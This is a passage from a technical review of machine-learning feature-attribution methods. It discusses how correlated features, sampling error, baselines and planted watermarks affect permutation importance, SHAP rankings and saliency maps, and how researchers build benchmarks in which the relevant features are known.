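which counts only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance. A feature with a coefficient of 1 then scores the same as an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.44. Exact copies, such as size and registry size in the flats example, both score zero. Conditional permutation is therefore suited to finding features that add information to the rest, and it will push a strong predictor down the ranking if the data contain a near-copy.

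Retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, also avoids extrapolation and lowers the scores of correlated features in the same way. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled temperature and retrained the forest, presumably because other columns could replace it. They advise removing or shuffling correlated features together and retraining, because single-feature scores don't measure how much a pair contributes jointly.

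### Testing for extrapolation

Conditional permutation is slow on large data sets, and retraining for every feature is expensive. A cheaper first step is to check whether ordinary shuffling leads to much extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle a feature. For each resulting row, compute the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves.
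3. Do the same for the random column, which is independent of everything and so provides a benchmark.
4. Randomly swap the two distances within each row many times, to find out how often chance alone would produce so large an average difference.

In a simulation with 500 rows and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test for dependence gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for those two. The median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. In a second simulation, the test also detected the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are completely dependent but uncorrelated. In a third, with two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features, ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last and conditional importance ranked them first.

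Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer and any excess over it as inflation, which overstates the damage from extrapolation. In their first simulation, the correlated features would have a permutation importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0.875 even if both were computed from the true function instead of a forest. Part of the gap therefore exists because the two methods measure different things.

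The test fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose until the test could no longer identify them. Gene studies often have thousands of features, so for such data Foote and Krizanc first combine correlated features into a few summary columns.

### The feature that gets in first

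In gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this concentrates credit on whichever feature in a correlated group the trees happen to use first.

Suppose A and B predict the target equally well and have a correlation of 0.9. A tiny chance difference leads the first tree to split on A, which removes some of the signal that A and B share. Once the model has taken everything A can provide, B can contribute only through the 19% of its variance that A can't predict. It is less clear why later trees should return to A before then, since fitting A also reduces the reason to use it again. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that A keeps a slight advantage because each tree captures only part of its effect.

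One simulation used a group of five correlated features that contributed equally to the target. As trees were added to a single boosted model, the most important feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. The share stayed flat when separately trained models with the same total number of trees were averaged instead. A wider comparison used 50 features in ten groups, repeated each analysis 50 times on new data, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between repetitions.

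| Model or models explained | Stability, no correlation | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average of models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

The very large model was the least stable at every level of correlation, which fits the hypothesis. But it was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, and its predictions were the worst, so first-mover bias is probably not its only problem.

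DASH, the researchers' own method, trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings that exclude many features from each tree. It keeps the models that predict well, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. Retraining with different seeds was just as stable, so the models' independence seems to matter more than the selection.

Caraker and colleagues propose a Feature Stability Index to detect the problem. The index is the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP value across models, averaged over the rows and divided by the feature's overall importance. A feature with high importance and a high index probably belongs to a correlated group in which different features receive the credit in different models.

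They also report that DASH improves accuracy, but their accuracy measure assumes that correlated features deserve equal credit. That assumption suits their simulated target, which depends on the average of each group. If a target depended only on A, a method that always gave B a share of the credit would be stable but wrong about B's conditional relevance.

### Faithful, stable and complete

A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proves that no ranking method can solve this problem entirely. It considers a collection of models, where φⱼ(f) is the importance of feature j in model f, and defines three properties of a ranking:

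- It is faithful to a model f if j ranks above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the collection.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model gives j more importance than k and another gives k more than j. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

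To prove this, suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must place one of the two features, say j, above the other, k. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for the model that gives k more importance. But a ranking faithful to that model must place k above j, which is a contradiction. The researchers verified the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker.

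The proof is short because it assumes that two models disagree, and a single ranking can't match both. The result therefore applies only when models do disagree, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. The paper derives this disagreement for features that are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the achievable error unchanged, and for training methods that have no bias toward either one. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements of 569 tissue samples, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained XGBoost models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped in only 2% of comparisons because one is clearly more important.

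Which property to give up depends on the purpose. An auditor examining one deployed model can accept that another model would produce a different ranking. Someone who wants to learn about the data needs stability and should accept ties, which an average over many models provides approximately. Since averages are almost never exactly equal, Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if

|Z| = |Δ̄| / (s/√M) < 1.96

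where Δ̄ is the average difference in importance across M models and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

Establishing a small real difference can take many models. Limiting flips to 5% requires about 2.71 · s²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference. For worst perimeter and worst area, that is about 120 models. The paper reports no flips after averaging 50 models, although its formula gives about 14%. This is probably because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average used the same 50.

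### Retraining or sampling?

Rankings from neural networks also vary because KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, estimates Shapley values from random samples. Caraker and colleagues separated this sampling error from the effect of retraining. In the breast cancer data, which contain 435 pairs of features, they called a pair unstable if the two features swapped order more than 10% of the time.

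| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's sample of 50 background rows, same network | 47 (11%) |
| KernelSHAP's sample of 200 background rows, same network | 18 (4%) |
| The network itself, retrained 20 times | 380 (87%) |

Retraining clearly mattered more, though 87% probably overstates its effect. Each retraining generally used a different train/test split, so the scores also came from different test rows. For XGBoost, keeping the split fixed lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. The count also weights a swap between two unimportant features the same as a change at the top of the ranking.

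In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied the training seed and the seed for choosing background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two data sets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while SHAP's sampling caused more on two with about 45,000. The breast cancer result fits this pattern.

Noise features can also change how the other features rank. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained networks on protein and metabolite measurements from 60 samples of infected and uninfected cells, then retrained them with up to 4,000 columns of random numbers added to the metabolite data. As they added more noise, the ranking of the original features agreed less with the ranking from the noise-free data, although agreement generally stayed high. Adjusting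 layer sizes to the number of inputs made the rankings more stable for one network design and less stable for another.

### The largest of a thousand errors

Even if each score has only a small random error, a long list of noise features is likely to contain a large one. Suppose the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.01, and one relevant feature has a true importance of 0.03. This is three standard errors above zero, so it would look convincing if it were the only feature tested. The noise features all have a true importance of zero, but the highest score among them grows with their number:

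| Number of noise features | Typical highest score among them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.044 |

With 1,000 noise features, the highest noise score is typically above 0.03. The relevant feature's score also varies, and the feature ranks first in only about 41% of runs. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard error to 0.005 and lowers the highest noise score to about 0.016. The relevant feature then ranks first more than 99% of the time.

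### Is the top feature really the top feature?

Many scores are averages over random samples, so a single run is enough to estimate their standard errors, which measure how much the scores would vary between runs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use these standard errors to test whether the feature with the highest estimated score also has the highest true score.

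An ordinary comparison would ignore the fact that the feature came first partly because its error was favourable. Their test therefore asks how surprising its score would be, given that it won, if a particular rival were at least as important. It repeats this for every rival and uses the largest p-value. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the winner passes at the 5% level if

φ̂₁ − φ̂₂ > 1.96 · √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

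where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two estimated scores. With standard errors of 0.01, the gap must exceed 0.028. A noise feature at 0.032 would therefore not pass if the relevant feature scored 0.03. The test needs no further correction for the number of features, because a false winner has to beat all of them. After confirming the first rank, the procedure tests the second, and so on until a rank fails. A variant tests whether the top K features are the right ones, regardless of their order.

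Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on neural networks trained on five data sets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On data about German borrowers, the 5% test couldn't confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

If a rank fails the test, more sampling may settle it. The number of samples needed grows with 1/(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂)², so halving the gap between the two estimates quadruples the samples needed, and an exact tie can never be resolved. Repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds produces too many false positives. One algorithm avoids this by discarding both features' samples whenever their comparison fails. Another uses a stricter test that remains valid at any stopping point.

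The tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, roughly normal and independent of each other. They also cover only the randomness reflected in the standard errors. For local SHAP scores, this randomness comes from sampling with the model held fixed, so a significant rank may still change after retraining. The tests also don't test whether the score measures the right thing. With enough samples, they would confirm that a feature the model doesn't use ranks above one it does use if the unused feature has the larger conditional Shapley value.

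### How much disagreement is a lot?

Some variation between runs is unavoidable, so Hwang and colleagues compared it with the disagreement between random rankings. Their null model draws random rankings around one reference order, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs of features it reverses. They varied how widely the rankings were scattered around that order, calculated the average disagreement at each setting, and used the lowest average as a threshold. For the sizes of the scores, they used a similar model that randomly divides a fixed total among the features.

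They applied this to SHAP explanations with 100 background rows, the number that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. Hardly any pairs of runs disagreed by more than the threshold when compared by the sizes of the scores, but up to 49% did when compared by which features were in the top three. The 49% figure came from one kind of neural network on a data set of 45,000 borrowers. Such small changes in size can reorder the list when scores are close together. For example, if four features score 0.051, 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, shifts of 0.002 are enough to change which feature ranks first.

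For the same network and data set, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. Choosing more representative background rows reduced this to 32.0%. On the two small data sets, the most important feature kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. The thresholds depend on how much scatter the researchers allowed, so these percentages aren't significance tests, but the instability of the top-ranked feature doesn't depend on any threshold.

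### A score that rewards stability

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build the variation into the ranking itself. They draw many samples of rows with replacement, retrain the model on each, and compute each feature's total absolute SHAP value on the rows left out. The new score is

RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀) · m²/s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, m is the median of its other scores and s is the standard deviation of all its scores. A feature ranks high if it contributes often, strongly and consistently.

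In a simulation with 600 rows, ten relevant features and 990 noise features, a single SHAP run put four relevant features at the top. But x₁, the strongest by design, scored about zero and ranked 669th. With 1,000 resampled runs, RoSHAP ranked x₁ first and placed eight of the ten relevant features in the top twelve. Ten runs were enough to put eight in the top ten. The comparison may overstate RoSHAP's advantage, because x₁ practically never scored zero in the 1,000 runs, so the single run was either very unlucky or different in some other way.

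The RoSHAP formula can rank correlated features too low when they receive credit in different runs. Suppose two interchangeable features each score 10 in half of the runs and zero in the rest. Each has a RoSHAP of 0.5 × 10²/5 = 10. An independent feature that scores about 4, with a standard deviation of 1, gets 4²/1 = 16 and ranks above both, although their average score is higher, at 5. RoSHAP thus penalises the features that first-mover bias affects, while DASH would share the credit between them.

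### What averaging can cure

Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs between runs. Suppose the error in one run has variance σ², and a share c of that variance comes from something all the runs have in common, such as the training data. The variance of an average over R runs is then

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/R]

If c is zero, the error shrinks towards zero as runs are added. In the example with 1,000 noise features, if half the variance is shared, the standard error can't fall below 0.007, and the highest noise score stays near 0.023 however many runs there are. An error that favours the same feature on every data set would add to this.

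| Source of error | Effect of averaging over runs |
|---|---|
| SHAP's random background rows | Shrinks towards zero |
| Which correlated feature boosting chooses first | Spreads the credit over the group, but no longer describes one particular model |
| Accidental patterns in the training data | Largely remains if every run uses the same data |
| Extrapolation by forests after shuffling | Remains |
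| Conditional Shapley credit for unused features | Remains |

The third row shows why retraining with new seeds doesn't replace collecting new data. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated data sets with seven training seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variation in scores. DASH cut the seeds' contribution from 0.636 to 0.089, but the data's contribution only from 0.588 to 0.405. Resampling the same rows, as RoSHAP does, roughly indicates how much the scores depend on the data, but every resample comes from the same original sample and tends to repeat its chance patterns.

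A feature's score also depends on whether you average SHAP values across models before or after taking absolute values. If a noise feature raises a prediction by 0.2 in one model and lowers it by 0.2 in another, averaging first gives zero. Taking absolute values first gives 0.2, and adding more models won't reduce it. The first-mover paper averages first, while the companion paper takes absolute values first. Taking absolute values first can therefore leave noise features with stable positive scores even when the models are trained on different data.

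A common shortcut replaces SHAP's random background rows with a few cluster centres found by K-means. This makes SHAP more repeatable but introduces an error that all runs share. Hwang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the variation between runs, then compared the results with explanations that used the full training data as background. For a decision tree on the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-means, and in only 6% when it came from random rows.

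## When do attribution maps follow the image instead of the model?

For images, people usually view the pixels' scores as a heat map over the picture. In one well-known success of these maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a model that told photographs of horses from photographs of cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was typical of one class, and so seemed to have exposed a shortcut the model had learned.

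But a watermark is also bright and has sharp edges, and a map might highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested this in *Feature salience* (February 2026) by adding their own watermarks.

### The watermark experiment

The researchers took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. The first had a light, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. The second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermark. They trained small convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, on each version.

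The table gives the AUC of these networks on new pictures. AUC here is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. In these runs, the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

| Watermark in training | Tested where informative | Tested where uninformative | Tested where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
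| Uninformative | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Absent | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The first model relies on the watermark, since its AUC falls from 0.918 to 0.793 when the watermark is no longer linked to dogs. The second model performs about equally well in all conditions.

The researchers then took 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of it that can average over several baselines), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the network and keeps only its positive part at each step. For comparison, they also treated the output of an edge filter and the raw pixel values as if they were attributions. Neither involves a model. They measured

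relative importance = mean |score| in the watermark's area / mean |score| in the whole picture

A value of 1 means that the area's share of the total importance equals its share of the picture. The watermark covered 12% of the picture, so a value of 1.8 gives it about 22% of the total importance. The next table shows the averages for dog pictures with the watermark in a fixed position. It also shows how much of the variation in relative importance two factors explain across all test pictures.

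| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training | Explained by presence in the test picture | Explained by informative or uninformative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 67% | 3% |
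| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixels | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 51% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24. The score therefore depended mostly on whether the test image contained a watermark, and little on whether the watermark was useful to the model.

The figures of 2% to 3% somewhat understate the influence of training because they include the pictures without a watermark, where there is little reason for the first two models' maps to differ. The published means and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10% to 20% among pictures with a watermark. This still helps little in practice, because a person debugging a model has only one map, and its relative importance would look suspicious whether it was 1.6 or 1.8.

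The highest scores came from models trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues take this as further evidence that the maps depend mainly on the picture. However, watermarks did disturb these models. In the accuracy table, their AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.850 when half of the pictures had a watermark. A map that highlights the watermark is therefore partly right about the model, though it would mislead someone looking for a shortcut learned in training. The second model is harder to judge, because it may use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to correct for the brightness that the watermark adds.

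### Inverted colours and lightness

Image files usually store dark pixels as small numbers and light pixels as large ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the models were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in models trained without watermarks, where it showed no clear change. This happened even for the model that relied on the watermark, so someone using these maps to look for shortcuts could have missed a real one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

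A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. A model trained on this version relied heavily on lightness. Its AUC was 0.968, but it fell to 0.643 on data where dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes.

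Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness similar importance in dark and light pictures when the model had no reason to use it. When the model did rely on lightness, Deconvolution gave it more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, which is what a good shortcut detector should do.

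### Why light pixels get large scores

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that several methods have the same form:

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (a gradient or modified gradient for feature j)

Integrated Gradients has this form by definition. Gradient times input and LRP-ε also have it, with a baseline x′ of zero. DeepLIFT has it too, and replaces the gradient at each step of the network with an average slope. LRP-ε is identical to gradient times input if the network's only non-linear units are ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

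Only the second factor depends on the model. The first is large for any pixel far from the baseline. Suppose a picture has two pixels, a light one from a watermark (x₁ = 0.9) and a dark one from an animal's fur (x₂ = 0.2), and the model is

f = 0.5x₁ + x₂

The model is twice as sensitive to the fur. Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Baseline | Watermark pixel | Fur pixel |
|---|---|---|
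| Black (0) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| White (1) | −0.05 | −0.80 |

The watermark ranks first with a black baseline because it is light, but the fur ranks first with a grey or white baseline. Reversing the colour code while leaving the baseline at zero turns a black baseline into a white one, which explains why the watermark lost importance in the experiment. Each row of the table is correct for its own baseline. The black row shows how much each pixel adds compared with a black picture, but few people who look at a heat map have that comparison in mind.

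Multiplying by the input makes more sense when zero means that nothing is there. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from the amounts put into two investments. Gradient times input then gives each investment's contribution, and zero euros means no investment. A black pixel doesn't mean that nothing is there, and in a picture of a black cat, it may be the part that matters.

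Multiplying by the input doesn't explain every result. LRP-αβ also uses products of inputs and weights, but it treats positive and negative contributions separately, and reversing the colours didn't reverse its scores. Deconvolution also highlighted the watermark, although it doesn't multiply by the input.

### Does a better baseline help?

Koenen and Wright tested how well different attribution methods separate relevant from irrelevant features, using tabular data instead of images. They simulated 20 features, ten of which affected the target, and trained neural networks on them. For each of 1,000 test rows, they counted how many of the ten features with the largest absolute scores were relevant. A random ranking would place five relevant features in the top ten on average. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

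Methods that average over many baselines taken from the data, such as DeepSHAP, were the most reliable overall. Methods with a single baseline did clearly worse, even when that baseline was the mean of each feature. Gradient times input generally did worse still, especially when effects were non-linear.

A relevant feature scores zero on any row where it equals the baseline, so it can rank below an irrelevant feature with a small accidental score. Averaging over several baselines doesn't fix this in a linear model, because it gives the same scores as using their mean as the only baseline. The advantage of averaging must therefore come from the nonlinear relationships the networks learned. Koenen and Wright suggest that using several baselines may also keep the scores of irrelevant features closer to zero.

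Plain gradients have no baseline, and they separated the two groups almost perfectly when the effects were linear. But they don't measure how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction, and they can miss features where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Deconvolution can miss such features too, so its good results in the lightness study don't make it a safe replacement.

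The average picture would be a natural baseline for images. A light watermark would still differ from it and could get a large score, but a watermark of average brightness might almost disappear from the map.

### Comparing the map with one from a random model

If an attribution map follows the image instead of the model, replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers should change the map little. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* and found that the maps before and after were similar, both by eye and by rank correlation.

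Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replying to that paper, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. The test pictures were handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network, so any two maps agree on most of the picture. The comparison also used absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

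With absolute values and the black pixels left out, the correlation settled at around 0.4. Multiplying each digit image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.42. The remaining similarity therefore came from the image, through the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported results with and without signs in a fuller paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and added a second check. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradient maps changed in both checks, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of Deconvolution, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

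For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible long after that. Someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also offer a reason why maps can follow edges even when they are not multiplied by the input. In a network with one layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. Inside a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter's weights are random. This may partly explain why Deconvolution highlighted the watermark under both colour codes, although the argument covers only this simple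 network.

### What the randomisation check can establish

A method can fail the check because of the task rather than the method. A picture of a digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both be reasonable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The paper shows this with example maps, so it is unclear how consistently it happens, but a few clear examples are enough to disprove the claim that the method ignores the model.

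A worthless map can also pass the check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity to each other, so a noise map gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which raises the scores of gradient maps.

Randomising only the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the picture, and these parts tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the next layer. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after this randomisation.

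In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of each picture and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse in the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation check can show whether a map responds to the model at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass it.

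*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes, one that reduces the influence of noise by averaging and one that avoids similarity measures. The original check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image model and compared the maps by absolute rank correlation.

### How far the watermark result reaches

There seems to be no published reply to the watermark study yet, but the dispute over randomisation suggests an obvious objection. Relative importance uses absolute values, which hide much of what a model contributes to a map. A model that treats the watermark as evidence for dogs should tend to give it positive scores for that class. If the watermark is uninformative, positive and negative scores might partly cancel. The signed scores could therefore differ between the two models even though their absolute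 sizes are similar. Clark and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to add to their experiment. Their result still applies to anyone who judges a map by how strongly it highlights each area.

The five methods also provide less evidence than five independent methods would. Gradient SHAP had only the zero baseline, which makes it nearly the same as Integrated Gradients, and their averages in the table differ by at most 0.05. LRP-ε belongs to the same family. Because Gradient SHAP had only the zero baseline, the experiment also didn't test averaging over many real pictures, the approach that worked best in Koenen and Wright's simulations.

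All the networks were small and convolutional, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models or to transformers, the design behind many current image models. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) tested three architectures and found that attribution maps can differ greatly between them even on the same task. It also found that popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform edge detectors.

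The type of shortcut also matters. The watermark was only moderately informative. A model that used it alone would have been right 80% of the time, and the animals themselves supported an AUC of about 0.9. A shortcut that predicted the class perfectly might have changed the maps more. The lightness study weakens this objection, because its model depended far more on the shortcut and most maps still followed the brightness of the picture.

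Every watermark in the study was lighter than most of its surroundings, but the reversed colours suggest what would happen to a dark watermark under the usual code and a black baseline. If a hospital's scanner left a black mark on most scans of sick patients, a model could learn to diagnose from the mark, yet Integrated Gradients would give the mark's blackest pixels a score of exactly zero.

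## How do researchers build tests in which the relevant features are known?

In the watermark experiment, the researchers knew where the watermark was because they had put it there. To count how often an attribution method credits irrelevant features, researchers must know which features are irrelevant, and with real data they rarely do. They therefore simulate data from a formula, alter real data, or build the model themselves.

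The main difficulty is that the model may not follow the rule that generated the data. It may ignore a relevant feature that it doesn't need, and a correct attribution will then give that feature a low score and seem to have missed it. It may also use a noise feature, as the decision tree for the flats used the lottery number, and the high score that a correct attribution gives that feature will look like a false positive.

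*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the first problem with two training pictures. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. A network learned to classify both pictures correctly. When the researchers showed it only the edge objects, it was right every time. When they showed it only the central objects, it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A map that left the central object blank would therefore be correct, but a benchmark that counted both objects as relevant would penalise it. Two pictures are an extreme case, but larger data sets can also have several rules that fit equally well.

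### Data simulated from a formula

The simplest method is to generate the target from a few features and add others that don't affect it. *ChaosMining* (2024) does this with 15 formulas, which use between one and ten features. By default, each data set has 10,000 rows and 100 noise features. The researchers trained neural networks to predict each formula's result, then checked how many of the k highest-ranked features were relevant, where k is the number of features in the formula. With ten relevant features, a random ranking would place about 9% of them in the top ten.

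The benchmark also includes pictures and sound. Each picture contains a small photograph of, for example, a cat or a truck, inside a larger image of flowers or random dots. The photograph determines the label and covers 2% of the picture. Each sound recording has ten channels, and only one contains the spoken word that the network has to recognise.

The researchers tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation, which sets a feature to zero and records the change in output. Plain gradients were generally the best at finding the relevant features, which is surprising because they were the least accurate of the three methods whose correct values the researchers calculated from the formulas. Integrated Gradients came closest to its correct values but produced worse rankings than plain gradients.

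The choice of baseline is a likely explanation. Every method except plain gradients used a baseline of zero, which was also the average value of the features, so relevant features often scored close to zero. The same happened in Koenen and Wright's simulations with single baselines. *ChaosMining* didn't test methods that average over many baselines.

All four methods did better when the network predicted better. Wider networks predicted worse, and the researchers suggest these networks may have memorised noise features. If so, some of the credit the methods gave to noise features correctly described what the network used. The benchmark can't show how much of it did, because it supplies the formula behind the data but not the rule the network learned.

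In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark et al. hid shapes made of four squares in noisy images and tested 16 attribution methods on networks that classified at least 80% of the images correctly. This threshold excludes networks that learned nothing, but the researchers acknowledge that a network may still have used only some of a shape's pixels. A method that missed part of a shape could therefore have been right. A method that credited pixels outside the shape is more likely to have been wrong, although an 80% accurate network may also have learned some noise.

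Newer tests still use this construction. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a signal to a known part of a time series, and one data set in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has 20 features, 15 of which are noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The researchers assume that a trained network uses the shapes, since the backgrounds don't help to predict the class. That is a good reason to count attribution to the background as an error. But a network can tell a square from a circle by a single corner, so it may not need the rest of the shape.

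### Making the planted feature necessary

High accuracy is better evidence that a model uses the planted feature if no model could achieve that accuracy without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) met this condition in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by changing the labels as well as the inputs.

Researchers started with photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. The birds no longer carried any information about the labels, so no model could expect to be right more than half the time on new photographs. The researchers then altered every photograph that had one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A model that now gets 95% right must be using the watermark. With 200 test photographs, the probability of guessing that well is less than one in 10⁴³.

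The labels don't have to be completely random. If each picture keeps its original label with probability r, then

expected accuracy without the planted feature ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

For r = 0.8, a model with 95% accuracy still has to use the watermark, but it may also use the bird.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pictures with random labels and five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or colour. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers then measured the share of the total absolute attribution that fell within the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, because the rest of the picture had no relation to the label, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the picture.

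The region counted as relevant has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If only one class has a watermark, a network can recognise the other class by the watermark's absence, and an attribution method is then right to credit the empty corner. In practice, the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so an attribution map could be misleading about why the network chose the class without one.

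Some of the 31% is probably not error, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% for one watermarked picture and 80% for another, and the difference comes from the birds. Both predictions are correct, but the birds still affect the output that the attribution method explains. High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but not that it ignores everything else.

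Zhou and colleagues also varied r to see whether the methods noticed when the birds became more useful. They applied the Shapley formula to accuracy, treating the altered region as one player and the rest of the picture as the other. For a perfect model, the altered region should receive at least

1.5 − r

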